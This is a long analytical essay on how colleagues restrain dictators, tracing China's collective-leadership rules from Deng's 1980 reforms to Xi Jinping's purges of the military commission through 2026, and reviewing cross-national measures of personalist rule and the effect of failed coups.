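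The totals also don't show why the insiders acted. They may have been resisting a leader who was taking too much power, as in the model, or they may simply have wanted his job. How long-serving dictators leave office is a better test of the model. If Svolik is right, an established autocrat should usually leave office for reasons unrelated to his inner circle. He cites Saddam Hussein, who fell to a foreign invasion, Muammar Qaddafi, who fell to an uprising, and Stalin, who died of a stroke.

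The risk of a coup should also decline with time in office, because more of the surviving leaders will have become established. But it would decline even if no survivor had gained power, as long as colleagues removed the weakest leaders first. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a measure of a leader's power that does not depend on how long he stayed in office.

### Why regular meetings help

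To catch a leader early, colleagues need reliable information about what he is doing. Boix and Svolik argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that councils, politburos, parties and legislatures can provide this information.

Suppose a regime needs 60 percent of all power to survive and its leader has 25 percent. He needs allies with the other 35 percent, so he promises them a share of the benefits of ruling, such as money or jobs. There is plenty to share in good times but nothing in a crisis, so allies who receive nothing cannot tell whether there is a crisis or the leader has cheated them. If they always believe him, he can invent a crisis whenever he likes, but if they revolt whenever they are suspicious, they will sometimes attack a leader who kept his word.

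Regular meetings with known rules let the allies compare what each has received and check the leader's account. They also make some violations obvious, such as canceling a meeting or filling a post without the required vote. In the numerical example above, a leader with 20 percent of the power would try to take more if his allies noticed a quarter of his attempts, but not if they noticed half. An honest leader benefits too, because his allies are less likely to overthrow him by mistake.

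In Boix and Svolik's statistical analysis, leaders with such institutions lasted longer and were less vulnerable to economic downturns. This supports their argument, but leaders who already feel secure may be more willing to accept a legislature, which could explain part of the link.

### When the same meetings stop working

Colleagues who discover that the leader has cheated still have to punish him, and each one's decision depends on what he expects the others to do. Boix and Svolik give each ally slightly different private information about how much he would gain under a challenger. As a result, an ally who is undecided treats every possible turnout as equally likely. He joins a revolt if

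value of the challenger's offer > share of allies who must join × (reward for loyalty + punishment for a failed revolt).

Suppose the reward for loyalty is worth 4 and the punishment is 10. If half the allies must join for a revolt to succeed, an ally wants an offer worth at least 7 before he abandons an honest leader, or 5 if the leader has cheated him of his reward. A stronger leader can survive more defections. If nine-tenths of the allies must join, even a cheated ally wants 9, so a strong leader who cheats is safer than a weak one who keeps his promises.

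Gehlbach and coauthors show what this means for institutions, using a model in which a leader needs help from two colleagues in two successive crises. The following numbers meet the model's conditions, provided that a colleague who refuses to help in the second crisis gets no final reward. Helping costs each colleague 3 per crisis, or 6 in total. Each gets 4 at the end if the leader survives, so the leader must also pay each of them 2 after the first crisis to make helping worthwhile. Survival is worth 5 to the leader, which leaves him 1 if he pays both.

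If the leader secretly pays only one colleague, he saves 2 but has only one helper in the second crisis. When the two colleagues cannot compare payments, he gains by cheating if his chance of surviving with one helper is above 60 percent. At exactly 60 percent, cheating leaves him with 5 × 0.6 − 2 = 1, the same as if he paid both. A council lets both colleagues see the cheating and withdraw their support together, so he pays what he owes.

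Above 75 percent, the council no longer restrains the leader. Each colleague now expects to gain by helping him in the second crisis even if the other refuses, because 4 multiplied by anything above 0.75 exceeds the 3 lost by helping. Neither will therefore abandon the leader, though both know he has cheated.

Myerson, in *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), places more weight on shared expectations. A leader's supporters may come to expect certain treatment from him, and these expectations work like a personal constitution that he must respect to keep their trust. Boix and Svolik doubt that expectations decide whether a revolt happens when the stakes are so high, and they put more weight on who has power and what the leader pays. The two-colleague model allows for both views. Between 60 and 75 percent, what colleagues expect of one another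 decides the outcome, but outside that range the leader's strength decides it. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) similarly treat the division of benefits and a way to enforce the deal as parts of any power-sharing arrangement.

### China as the example in 2012

In his book, published in November 2012, Svolik used contemporary China as an example of regular, institutionalized changes of leader. The top party and government bodies met regularly and made decisions by consensus. Presidents and premiers could serve no more than two five-year terms, and informal rules set similar term limits and retirement ages for party leaders.

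Svolik thought these rules restrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, the leaders of the 1990s and 2000s, only because each governed amid evenly balanced coalitions. Formal institutions had not restrained Mao or Deng Xiaoping, who had followings that no colleague could match. Xi Jinping became party leader the same month the book came out, and later removed the presidency's term limit. Xi's rise undermines Svolik's example more than the theory, which allows for institutions to fail when the balance of power shifts. But the theory did not give Xi's colleagues a way to measure that balance while they could still act.

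## China from shared rule to Xi Jinping, 1978–2026

Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, became the most powerful politician in China in 1978, two years after the arrest of the Gang of Four. Deng and other veterans wanted to stop any later leader from ruling as Mao had, and over the next two decades the party adopted term limits, retirement ages, a division of work among its leaders and a timetable for replacing them. Xi Jinping, party leader since 2012, has abolished or ignored most of these arrangements.

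### Deng's speech of 1980

On 18 August 1980, Deng addressed an enlarged meeting of the Politburo. In the speech, published as *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership* (Deng, 1980), he blamed the disasters of Mao's later years partly on Mao but mainly on institutions that had failed to restrain him. Party committees had taken over work that belonged to the government. Inside each committee, a few secretaries, especially the first secretary, decided everything, and members seldom voted.

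Deng announced that Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, would hand the premiership to Zhao Ziyang, and that five elderly vice-premiers, including Deng himself, would step down. He argued that a person with too many posts does none of them well and keeps better candidates out, and that old leaders should find successors while they can still advise them. He also said that no official should hold a post indefinitely, and that a party secretary should have one vote, like any other committee member.

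These principles suited Deng, whose main rival was Hua. By the summer of 1981 Hua had lost the party chairmanship too. Deng replaced him as chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the army.

Deng said he wanted to strengthen the party's leadership, and he proposed nobody outside the party to enforce the new rules. He called for organizations that would supervise officials impartially, but the obvious candidate, the new discipline commission, was a party body. Shirk (2018), in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, quotes Deng's refusal to accept a "Western-style separation of powers". Three decades later, Xi used the commission to remove his rivals.

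### Written rules and customs

In a June 1981 resolution, the party promised to end "the virtually lifelong tenure of leading cadres", according to the China Media Project, a research group. The 1982 state constitution then barred the president, the vice president and the premier from serving more than two consecutive five-year terms.

In the 1980s the presidency was largely ceremonial. The general secretary ran the party, and the chairman of the Central Military Commission controlled the army. No written rule limited how long either could serve.

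| Rule | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive terms as president, vice president or premier | End lifelong tenure | State constitution from 1982; repealed for the president and vice president in 2018 |
| Retirement ages and two terms per post for officials below the top | Make room for younger people | Written regulations |
| Retirement from the Politburo at 70, later 68 | Renew the top leadership | Custom from 1997 |
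| Two terms as general secretary | Change leaders regularly | Custom |
| Separate policy areas for members of the Politburo Standing Committee | Stop one leader from deciding everything | Custom, endorsed in party documents |
| A successor in training about five years ahead | Avoid a fight over the leadership | Custom |

The customs were easy to bend, and leaders sometimes created them to get rid of someone. In 1997 Jiang Zemin, then general secretary, introduced a retirement age of 70 for the Politburo, which removed his rival Qiao Shi. Jiang, who was 71, exempted himself. In 2002 the limit fell to 68, which forced out another popular leader, Li Ruihuan. Shirk reports that advisers to Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao, hoped he would write a two-term limit for the general secretary into the party's constitution, but Hu never did.

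### Leaders outside the rules

None of the new limits applied to Deng. He led the country as chairman of the Military Commission until November 1989, and then for several years without any office. In 1987 the party leadership secretly agreed to refer the most important questions to him. He and other elders forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in January 1987 and Zhao Ziyang during the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

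Fewsmith (2021) argues in *Balances, Norms and Institutions* that the post-Mao rules never restrained the most powerful leaders. In the 1980s, strong rivals held them back instead. Deng had to work with Chen Yun, a conservative who had entered the Politburo fourteen years before him. As premier, Zhao could not choose the head of the State Planning Commission, and Hu Yaobang did not control the party's propaganda department. These balances depended on the particular leaders involved and did not outlast them.

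Hu Jintao's peaceful succession in 2002 is the best evidence that the party had learned to follow rules, but it also carried out a choice Deng had made a decade earlier. Jiang was the first leader of a communist country to give up his post without dying or facing a coup. Deng had told the Italian journalist Oriana Fallaci that it was "feudal" for a leader to choose his own successor, yet he picked Hu to succeed Jiang. When Qiao Shi had to retire in 1997, he told senior party members about Deng's decision, which made it hard for Jiang to promote a favorite aide.

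Jiang also kept a good deal of power. He remained chairman of the Military Commission until 2004 and chose both of its vice chairmen, whom Hu could never replace with his own people. The Politburo Standing Committee grew from seven members to nine in 2002, and two of the seats went to Jiang's protégés. Brezhnev had used the same method in 1971, but Jiang was retiring when he used it.

Shirk gives the rules more credit than Fewsmith does and describes the period before Xi as decades of institutionalized collective leadership. But their disagreement is small, because she also stresses that the most important rules were unwritten and that nobody outside the party could enforce them. Fewsmith's account seems more accurate for the top leadership. Among lower-ranking officials, whose superiors could enforce written retirement ages, the rules did bring regular turnover.

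### Why the party accepted a stronger leader

Under Hu Jintao, each member of the Standing Committee ran his own policy area and built his own network of supporters. This prevented one-person rule, but the members were reluctant to question one another for fear of splitting the leadership. They reached agreement mostly by giving each bureaucracy what it wanted. Corruption spread, and economic reform stalled.

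Bo Xilai, a Politburo member who ran the city of Chongqing, openly campaigned for a seat on the Standing Committee, and for a long time nobody stopped him. In February 2012 his police chief fled to an American consulate with evidence linking Bo's wife to the murder of a British businessman. Shirk writes that after this, much of the elite and the public welcomed a more forceful leader. Fewsmith thinks the party gave Xi a mandate to clean up corruption and that he exceeded it.

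The lack of a strong old guard may explain why nobody stopped Xi from exceeding it. According to PRI's summary of the China account in *When Can Dictators Go It Alone* (2023), by Leber, Carothers and Reichert, Hu left office in 2012 unpopular and without much authority, and the elders who had once watched over him were old. The new Standing Committee complicates this argument because at least three of its seven members had risen through Jiang's network, ten years after he retired. Jiang evidently still influenced appointments, but this did not let him control Xi afterwards.

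### Xi's first term, 2012–2017

Xi became general secretary and chairman of the Military Commission on the same day, 15 November 2012, and president in March 2013. Jiang had made Hu wait almost two years for the military post, but Hu gave up both party posts at once, so Xi could promote and dismiss generals from the start.

The anti-corruption campaign began within a month. On 6 December investigators detained Li Chuncheng, a deputy party chief in Sichuan who had been close to Zhou Yongkang, until recently the Standing Committee member in charge of the police and courts. The party announced a case against Zhou in July 2014, breaking the custom that protected Standing Committee members from prosecution even after they retired. Xi also moved against Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, the two generals whom Jiang had made vice chairmen of the Military Commission.

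Fewsmith points out that Xi must have needed the approval of the Standing Committee, and probably of retired leaders, for arrests at this level. His colleagues may well have thought Zhou deserved to be arrested, but by agreeing they gave up the custom that protected them.

By late 2017 the discipline commission had punished almost 1.4 million party members, including more than a hundred generals and admirals. The anti-corruption campaign let Xi remove people he could not have outvoted and break up the networks that supported them. Corruption was so common that deciding whom to investigate was itself a political power. One of the last officials removed before the 2017 party congress was Sun Zhengcai, a Politburo member many had seen as a possible successor to Xi.

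While the campaign went on, Xi moved decisions into new bodies that he chaired. A leading group on reform, with three other Standing Committee members as his deputies, usually met once a month and decided economic questions that the premier and his cabinet had previously handled. A National Security Commission gave Xi direct charge of internal security, and another group dealt with the internet. By Shirk's count, he eventually chaired eight such groups. The Standing Committee still met, but Xi controlled the agenda in many areas its members had once run.

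Xi also began reorganizing the army in 2015 and became commander-in-chief of its joint battle command. An officer told Shirk that generals had administered the army under Hu, whereas Xi ran it himself. The Military Commission and the cabinet had shared control of the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force that deals with unrest, until the commission took sole control in 2018.

In October 2016 the Central Committee named Xi the "core" of the leadership, a title Deng had given Jiang but Hu never received. The title carried no legal powers, but it made disagreement with Xi look like disloyalty to the party. Regulations issued in 2020 made this explicit by requiring Central Committee members to take the lead in upholding Xi's position as core. The committee formally elects the general secretary, so its members must now support the leader whose performance they are supposed to judge.

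### 2017 to 2022: the end of the timetable

In 2007 and 2012 the party held secret straw polls of senior officials before choosing its leaders. The results were only advisory, but Xi is widely thought to have become Hu's successor by beating Li Keqiang in the 2007 poll. In 2017 Xi replaced the polls with interviews. He spoke to 57 current and retired leaders himself, while colleagues interviewed 258 other officials and the Military Commission consulted 32 officers. The state news agency, Xinhua, said the polls had encouraged canvassing and bribery. That was probably true, but officials who had to give their opinions to Xi in person could hardly oppose his candidates.

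The congress of October 2017 wrote Xi's "Thought" into the party constitution. Only 78 of the 205 full members of the old Central Committee kept their seats, compared with about half at a normal congress. Xi still followed some customs. His ally Wang Qishan, who had run the anti-corruption campaign, retired at 69, and the new Standing Committee still included people associated with Jiang and Hu. But none of its members was young enough to take over in 2022 and serve two terms. Because there was no heir, ambitious officials had no alternative patron.

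On 11 March 2018 the national legislature removed the two-term limit for the president and vice president by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions and one invalid ballot. Headlines overstated the legal change, because Xi could already have led the party and the army indefinitely. But if the limit had stayed, someone else would have become head of state in 2023, with his own public profile and staff. The amendment also showed every official that Xi did not plan to step down after two terms.

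Public discussion of the change was brief. In August 2019, on the 115th anniversary of Deng's birth, two social media accounts run by the party's main newspaper posted a book extract on how he had ended lifelong tenure. The China Media Project reports that the posts soon disappeared.

Xi began a third term as general secretary in October 2022, at the age of 69. Under the age custom he should have retired. Premier Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, both 67, were young enough to stay but left the Central Committee. Of the four new members of the seven-man Standing Committee, three had previously worked under Xi, and most observers counted the fourth, Li Xi, as an ally too. No member now had an obvious base of support independent of Xi. The legislature gave him a third term as president the following March, by 2,952 votes to none.

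### Seven members to two

The same congress filled the seven seats on the Central Military Commission. Xi had chosen or retained all of the other six members, and five of them have since fallen from power.

| Member in October 2022 | Position | Fate by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in office |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice chairman | Expulsion from party and army, September 2026 |
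| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Expulsion, October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Member, soon also defense minister | Dismissal as minister, October 2023; later a death sentence with a reprieve |
| Liu Zhenli | Member, chief of the joint staff | Expulsion from party and army, September 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Member, head of political work | Suspension, November 2024; expulsion, October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Member, head of military discipline | Vice chairman since October 2025 |

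Zhang Youxia's fall was the most surprising. His father had been a close friend of Xi's father, and Xi had kept him in office at 72, well past the customary retirement age. On 24 January 2026 the defense ministry announced that he and Liu Zhenli were under investigation.

For seven months after that, both men kept their titles. China's party and state each have a military commission, and the two work as a single body. On 28 August the legislature's standing committee removed Zhang and Liu from the state commission. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) counted two remaining active members and noted that the party had not yet publicly removed Zhang and Liu from its own commission. On 21 September the Politburo approved expelling both men from the party. The Military Commission had already decided to expel them from the army, and military prosecutors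 were to take over their cases.

The purge also reached well below the commission. Phoebe Zhang (2026) reported in *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive* that six more generals lost their seats in the legislature in June, along with a senior financial regulator and Ma Xingrui, a former party chief of Xinjiang. By August, newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts, according to *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

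Xi had the same legal authority over the military after the seats on the Central Military Commission emptied. The state constitution makes the chairman responsible for the commission's work, so he never needed a majority. In practice, a chairman who depends on his deputies can lose control of the army, as Hu Jintao's experience suggests. The other members could also have told Xi that a plan would fail, or told one another that he had gone too far. Zhang Youxia was the most senior officer who had fought in a war, the 1979 border conflict with Vietnam. Xi's only remaining colleague on the commission, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in political and disciplinary work.

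### The October 2026 plenum

The Central Committee met in Beijing from 26 to 29 October 2026. According to People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 full members and 117 alternates, who can speak but not vote, attended. A year earlier, 168 full members and 147 alternates had attended. The 2022 congress had elected 205 full members and 171 alternates.

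The session confirmed the expulsion of 33 people, including Zhang Youxia. IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), which summarizes an article in *The Diplomat*, puts the total removed since 2022 at 37 full members and 15 alternates. It also reports 24 vacant full seats, which left 181 full members in office when the meeting opened. The session filled ten of the vacancies with alternates. Of the 181 full members, 19 did not attend, and only three of those were formally under investigation. Some may have been ill, but the absentees included the navy's commander and the air force's political commissar.

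The 162 members who attended included former alternates promoted to fill earlier vacancies, so fewer than 162 of the original 205 were present. Before the meeting, the Asia Society Policy Institute estimated that 77.4 percent of the original committee could still attend.

The Politburo had also shrunk, losing He Weidong, Zhang Youxia and Ma Xingrui from its 24 members. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich told The Straits Times that no sitting Politburo had lost so many members in one term since 1980 (*Tougher discipline, and Xi's authority, key at China's Communist Party's fifth plenum*, 2026). Zhang Shengmin joined the Politburo at the plenum, so the army was represented there again.

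Nobody new joined the Military Commission. IANS reported that three posts besides Xi's were filled, but of these members it named only Zhang Shengmin, whom it called the only remaining vice chairman. Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, still counted two of seven seats filled in early November, which fits the announcements.

The Soviet Central Committee saved Khrushchev in 1957 and removed him in 1964. China's Central Committee has the same formal right to choose the leader, but its members are poorly placed to use it. Shirk compares them with the cardinals of the Catholic Church, who also owe their rank to their leader. But cardinals keep their vote for a new pope until they turn 80, while a Chinese Central Committee member can lose his at any time by being expelled, which his colleagues then confirm. The committee also met only seven times in the five years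 to 2017, which gives members few chances to find out what the others think.

### Corruption, strength or insecurity

The party's explanation is corruption and indiscipline. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports the official findings that the two generals had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes in return for promotions. It gives no sums, dates or names of people who paid. An editorial in the army's newspaper added that they had undermined the party's "absolute leadership" over the military. The communiqué of the October plenum said the party had removed serious hidden dangers.

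Selling promotions was common in the Chinese army long before Xi, so the bribery charges are plausible. But they do not explain why these men were investigated only in 2026, even though Zhang had been a vice chairman since 2017. The charge of disloyalty is harder to assess, because it could mean anything from a plot to a policy disagreement.

Many analysts see the purges as proof of Xi's strength. James Char, a Singapore-based scholar, told The Straits Times that removing the protégés of Zhang and Miao had further strengthened Xi, and that whoever controls the army controls the party (*China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability*, 2026). Leber and his co-authors treat Xi's early purges as a result of his power more than a cause of it. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Xi accepts some disruption now in exchange for a more disciplined army later.

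The other reading is that Xi feels unsafe. Shirk argued this in 2018, calling his insecurity "glaring" despite his apparent grip on power. A leader who punishes disagreement, she wrote, will keep suspecting everyone, because he cannot tell who is loyal and who is pretending. The fall of Zhang Youxia years later fits her argument better than the purges of Xi's first term did. In those purges Xi removed other people's protégés, but He Weidong and Miao Hua, who were purged later, were men he had promoted himself.

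These readings answer different questions. Xi's removal of his senior general without visible resistance is strong evidence of how much power he has, but little evidence of why he wanted to do it. He may have discovered real corruption, feared a rival before the next congress, or both, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell. Perhaps the best evidence of insecurity is that Xi has let five seats on his high command fall empty, the first in 2023, when a confident leader with a free choice of officers would normally fill them. *The Diplomat*, as reported by IANS, argues that he has too few full generals to choose from and cannot risk promoting another man he would have to purge.

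Xi's motive may not matter much to his colleagues. Svolik had expected party institutions to hold Xi to two terms, and his theory implies that the colleagues should have acted while they still could. They might have refused to prosecute Zhou Yongkang in 2014. By 2026, even Zhang's powerful post and family friendship with Xi did not protect him.

### The succession before the 2027 congress

The party will hold its next congress in Beijing in the second half of 2027, according to China Military's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). It had begun selecting delegates by early November 2026, according to Lee's *내 후계자는 없다* ("I Have No Successor") (2026). Xi will be 74 at the congress, and most analysts expect him to take a fourth term, which would keep him in power until 2032. *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con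 la cúpula diezmada* (2026), from the Cuban news site 14ymedio, describes him as heading for that term with no heir and a leadership depleted by his own purges.

Analysts don't expect the Military Commission to return to full strength before the congress. Many of Xi's closest associates are likely to retire at the congress. Osman thinks this partly explains the emphasis on discipline, since their replacements will have fewer personal ties to Xi.

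Xi has good reason not to name a successor, because officials thinking about their next job would divide their loyalty between him and the heir. Both Hu and Xi trained for years before taking over, and Xi served as a vice chairman of the Military Commission from 2010. No civilian has been a vice chairman since Xi became chairman, so his successor may have to win over the army from scratch.

If Xi died suddenly, Vice President Han Zheng, who is 72 and no longer sits on the Politburo, would become head of state. The party has no deputy general secretary, so the Central Committee would have to choose a new leader, and the Military Commission would have one member left. When Hua Guofeng succeeded Mao in 1976, he at least had Mao's endorsement and the first vice chairmanship of the party. No retired leader could easily settle a dispute as Deng and Chen Yun once did, because Jiang Zemin died in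 2022 and Hu Jintao has had no visible influence since then.

Waiting to settle the succession is risky for Xi too. The Jamestown Foundation's *Terminal Authority* argues that he can probably dictate its terms for now, but that this power will shrink as officials increasingly plan for a future without him. Brezhnev had promoted his own favorite by the end of his life, but after his death the Politburo chose someone else. The Lowy Institute's *After Xi* considers cases ranging from sudden death or incapacity to an open challenge or coup, but does not predict which will happen. It warns that if Xi stays in power into old age, the system may become more rigid and repressive.

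## Measuring how far power is concentrated in one person, and whether it reverses, 1999–2026

Soviet leaders went back to sharing power after Stalin died in 1953, and Chinese leaders did the same after Mao. It is harder to say how often this happens, or whether power ever spreads out again while the same person is in office. To compare many countries, political scientists have tried to score each leader's personal power year by year. Their data show fairly clearly when leaders gain power, but much less clearly when they lose it.

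### From regime types to a yearly score

In 1999 the political scientist Barbara Geddes divided dictatorships into military, party-based and personalist regimes, depending on who ultimately held power. As Escribà-Folch and Timoneda explain, each regime kept one label for as long as it lasted. The same label covered Stalin's terror and the collective leadership that followed, so researchers could not use the types to study how personal rule grows or recedes within a regime.

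Svolik objected that the regime types measured different things, which made it hard to tell when a party dictatorship had become a personal one. Some researchers tried using leadership turnover instead. One measure gives Lenin, Stalin and Brezhnev the same score because it averages over the regime's whole life. Another gives every new regime the maximum score in its first year, when it has had only one leader.

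In their 2018 book, Geddes, Wright and Frantz treated personalism as something every dictatorship has to some degree. For each year from 1946 to 2010, they recorded eight signs of personal control, four in the security forces and four in the government and ruling party. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda later used the same eight signs.

Benin, in West Africa, shows how these signs can change. Junior officers from the south seized power in October 1972 and made Major Mathieu Kérékou, a northerner, head of a junta. In January 1975 one of the junta's ministers, Captain Janvier Assogba, tried and failed to overthrow him.

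| Question about the leader | Benin, 1972–1974 | Benin, 1975–1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Does he personally control the security forces? | Probably not; another officer, Michel Aikpé, ran the interior and security ministry | Yes; he took overall command of the army and militia |
| Has he created an armed unit loyal to himself? | No; the presidential guard was small and ceremonial | Yes; the guard grew and got the best weapons in the country |
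| Does he promote loyal officers or retire others? | Unclear; the junta purged senior officers, mostly southerners | Yes; more northerners became officers, and older southerners lost their posts |
| Does he jail or kill officers without a fair trial? | Unclear | Yes; Aikpé died in a shooting in June 1975, on a pretext |
| Does high office depend on loyalty to him? | Probably not; officers from different regions shared the cabinet | Probably; two officers who put down protests for him gained influence |
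| Has he created a new ruling party? | No | Yes, in November 1975 |
| Does he choose the party's executive committee? | No party | Unclear; he headed its six-man politburo |
| Is that committee absent or a rubber stamp? | No party | Unclear |

These answers are inferred from histories of the period, and the official coding may differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, Benin's published score rose from 0.23 just before the coup attempt to 0.65 by the end of 1975.

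The score comes from an item response model, which examiners also use to grade tests, rather than from a simple count of yes answers. The model assumes that each leader has a hidden level of personal control, much as a student has a hidden level of ability. It uses all the leaders' answers to estimate how likely a yes to each question is at each level, then finds the level that best explains each leader's answers.

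A simplified example with invented numbers uses two questions and three equally likely levels of personal control. The chance that a leader promotes loyal officers is 40 percent if his control is low, 70 percent if it is medium and 95 percent if it is high. The chances that he has his own armed unit are 5, 30 and 70 percent, respectively.

Suppose a leader promotes loyal officers but has no armed unit of his own. The probability of this pattern is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 if his control is low, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if it is medium and 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 if it is high. Dividing each figure by their total of 1.155 gives a 33 percent chance that his control is low, 42 percent that it is medium and 25 percent that it is high. If low counts as 0, medium as 0.5 and high as 1, his score is 0.46. If he then creates an armed unit, the chances become 2, 23 and 74 percent, and his score rises to 0.86.

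The real model uses a continuous scale and all eight questions. Kérékou's score of 0.65 places him above most other dictators, since the average is a little under 0.4. It does not mean that he had 65 percent of the power in Benin.

In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright measures personalism, party dominance and military rule as separate features that can each change from year to year. A party dictatorship can therefore become more personal without ceasing to be a party dictatorship, as China has under Xi.

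### When leaders gain power

On average, a leader's score rises quickly in his first years in office and levels off after about twenty years. But leaders stay in office for a mean of only 8.8 years and a median of five, so the averages for later years are based on a small group of long-serving leaders and probably overstate how high a typical leader's score gets.

In Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's data, 153 of the 209 leaders who began with a single move to control the government or party never made another. Leaders who began by taking over appointments to the party's executive committee took an average of 5.4 years to do so, compared with 2.3 years for those who began by making office depend on loyalty.

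How a leader came to power seems to affect his first military move. Of the 42 leaders whose first such move was to take personal control of the security forces, about 40 percent had won office in an election. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda suggest that these leaders had a weaker hold on the army and needed to reduce the risk of a coup.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz argue that a divided ruling group makes it easier for a leader to concentrate power, because the leader can bargain with each faction separately. Song and Wright, in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective*, apply a similar argument to Kim Il Sung. They think early factional divisions and the presence of several foreign backers let him take power first from the military and then from the Workers' Party.

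### What happens after a failed coup

The index rises most sharply after failed coups. Researchers matched its yearly scores for 114 countries to lists of coup attempts and found 139 failed coups against dictators between 1946 and 2010. A dictator's score rose by an average of 0.009 in years without a coup attempt and 0.06 in years when he survived one, more than six times as much.

The researchers then compared the same leaders in the three years before and after a failed coup, allowing for oil income, military spending and economic conditions. The predicted score rose 36 percent within two years, from 0.366 to 0.497, and then leveled off. Most of the rise was in control of the security forces. The change in control of the party and government was smaller and statistically uncertain.

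Dictators who survive a coup usually arrest the officers involved, so purges alone could have produced this result. When the researchers left purges out, the effect shrank slightly but remained significant.

To test whether failed coups cause the rise, the researchers also compared 23 leaders who had survived one with a group that had similar earlier scores. They drew this group from 39 leaders who had faced successful coups but no failed ones, reasoning that luck partly decides whether a coup succeeds. A year after the attempt, the survivors scored 0.06 higher than the comparison group. Assassination attempts and the start of civil wars had no strong effect of this kind.

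These results suggest that an attack from inside the regime changes the balance of power in a way that an outside threat does not. After a failed coup, the leader knows which colleagues are disloyal. The others know that a rival faction could have taken over and excluded them, so they may accept a stronger leader as the safer option. Khrushchev's colleagues faced a similar situation in 1957, although his opponents had tried to vote him out.

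Libya is the clearest case of collective leadership collapsing after a failed coup. Muammar Gaddafi chaired a Revolutionary Command Council of twelve officers from 1969. After some of them joined an attempt to overthrow him in 1975, the council shrank to five members, and Gaddafi formally abolished it in 1977. His score rose by 62 percent after the attempt.

The order of events in Algeria makes it harder to tell whether a failed coup caused power to concentrate or was a response to it. Houari Boumédiène took power in 1965 at the head of a 26-member Council of the Revolution. A rival faction under the army commander, Tahar Zbiri, gradually gained the upper hand in the council. In June 1967 Boumédiène stopped convening it and began making key decisions in the cabinet, where he had a majority. Zbiri attempted a coup that December. Boumédiène's score rose from 0.43 to 0.59 after the coup failed,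 but he had bypassed the council six months earlier, and Zbiri was partly reacting to that.

On average, scores were flat or fell slightly before failed coups, which counts against the idea that leaders were already taking over. But the index changes only once a year and is based on visible acts, so it could easily fail to show that a council has stopped meeting.

### Does power ever spread out again?

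The available evidence on reversals is indirect. A search found no study that counts falls in these scores and separates those under a sitting leader from those after his death or removal, though one may exist. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda track leaders' first, second and third steps toward personal power, but not steps back.

A rough calculation suggests that scores often fall. If every dictatorship's score had risen by 0.009 a year from 1950 to 2010, and each new leader had started where the last one stopped, the world average would have risen by 0.54, more than half the scale. It actually rose by less than a fifth of the scale. The mix of countries also changed as old dictatorships ended and new ones began, but many successors probably still started with lower scores than their predecessors in the same regime had reached.

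The wording of the questions probably exaggerates these drops. One question is whether the leader has created a new party since taking power. A yes presumably stands for as long as he is in office, even if the party starts to defy him. When a successor inherits the same obedient party, the answer goes back to no. The index therefore probably understates losses of power under one leader and overstates them when a new leader takes over.

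Sierra Leone shows the problem. President Siaka Stevens took personal control of the state after a failed coup in 1971, and his score rose from 0.25 to 0.59. In 1985 he handed power to Joseph Momoh, the loyal army chief he had picked. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda record that Momoh placed his own loyalists in the army that year and took control of the security forces in 1987. These may have been new steps for Momoh, but the state he inherited had been under personal rule for over a decade.

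For sitting leaders, there are only hints of decline. The average predicted score fell from 0.385 three years before a failed coup to about 0.36 one year before, which is too small a change to call a return to shared rule. Gaddafi also seemed to be losing power before the failed coup of 1975. He had given up the premiership in 1972 and his remaining administrative duties in 1974, but remained commander-in-chief. After the coup failed, he took far more power than he had given up.

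The effect of a failed coup is also weaker over a leader's whole time in office than in the first three years. This could mean that some leaders later lost part of what they had gained, or equally that leaders who never faced a coup caught up with them.

Other research identifies conditions that limit leaders' power. One test covered dictatorships from 1950 to 2019 and used a different measure of power. It compared how often books and other publications mention a leader with how often they mention his most prominent colleague. While a former leader of the same regime was still alive, the sitting leader's power was lower by about 17 percent of a standard deviation in the short run and 24 percent in the long run.

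Retired leaders can organize resistance in ways that other colleagues may not be able to. When President Miguel Alemán of Mexico considered breaking the one-term rule, former president Lázaro Cárdenas rallied discontented members of the ruling party behind another candidate, and Alemán backed down. But the statistical test relied mainly on what happened when former leaders died, so it is good evidence that personal power grows when a constraint disappears but no evidence that colleagues can restore one.

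Foreign investment is one of the few factors linked to less personal rule. Between 1970 and 2010, dictatorships that received more of it scored slightly lower on personal rule, mainly because their leaders were less likely to control military promotions or purge officers. However, companies may simply prefer to invest where a leader is already under some restraint.

When a leader dies, his colleagues have a chance to share power, but they do not always take it. Anceschi's *After Personalism* examines what happened to the elites of Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan when their long-serving leaders suddenly died. In Turkmenistan, Saparmurat Niyazov's successor, Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow, built a personality cult of his own and in 2022 passed the presidency to his son.

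Succession within a family seems especially unlikely to restore shared rule. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda think a relative who inherits power can usually take personal control sooner and with less risk of a backlash. Raúl Castro, who took over from his brother in Cuba in 2006, is one of only three leaders in their data who made all four military moves and none of the civilian ones. Stalin, by contrast, left behind several powerful rivals, which probably helps explain why the Soviet Union went back to collective leadership and Turkmenistan did not.

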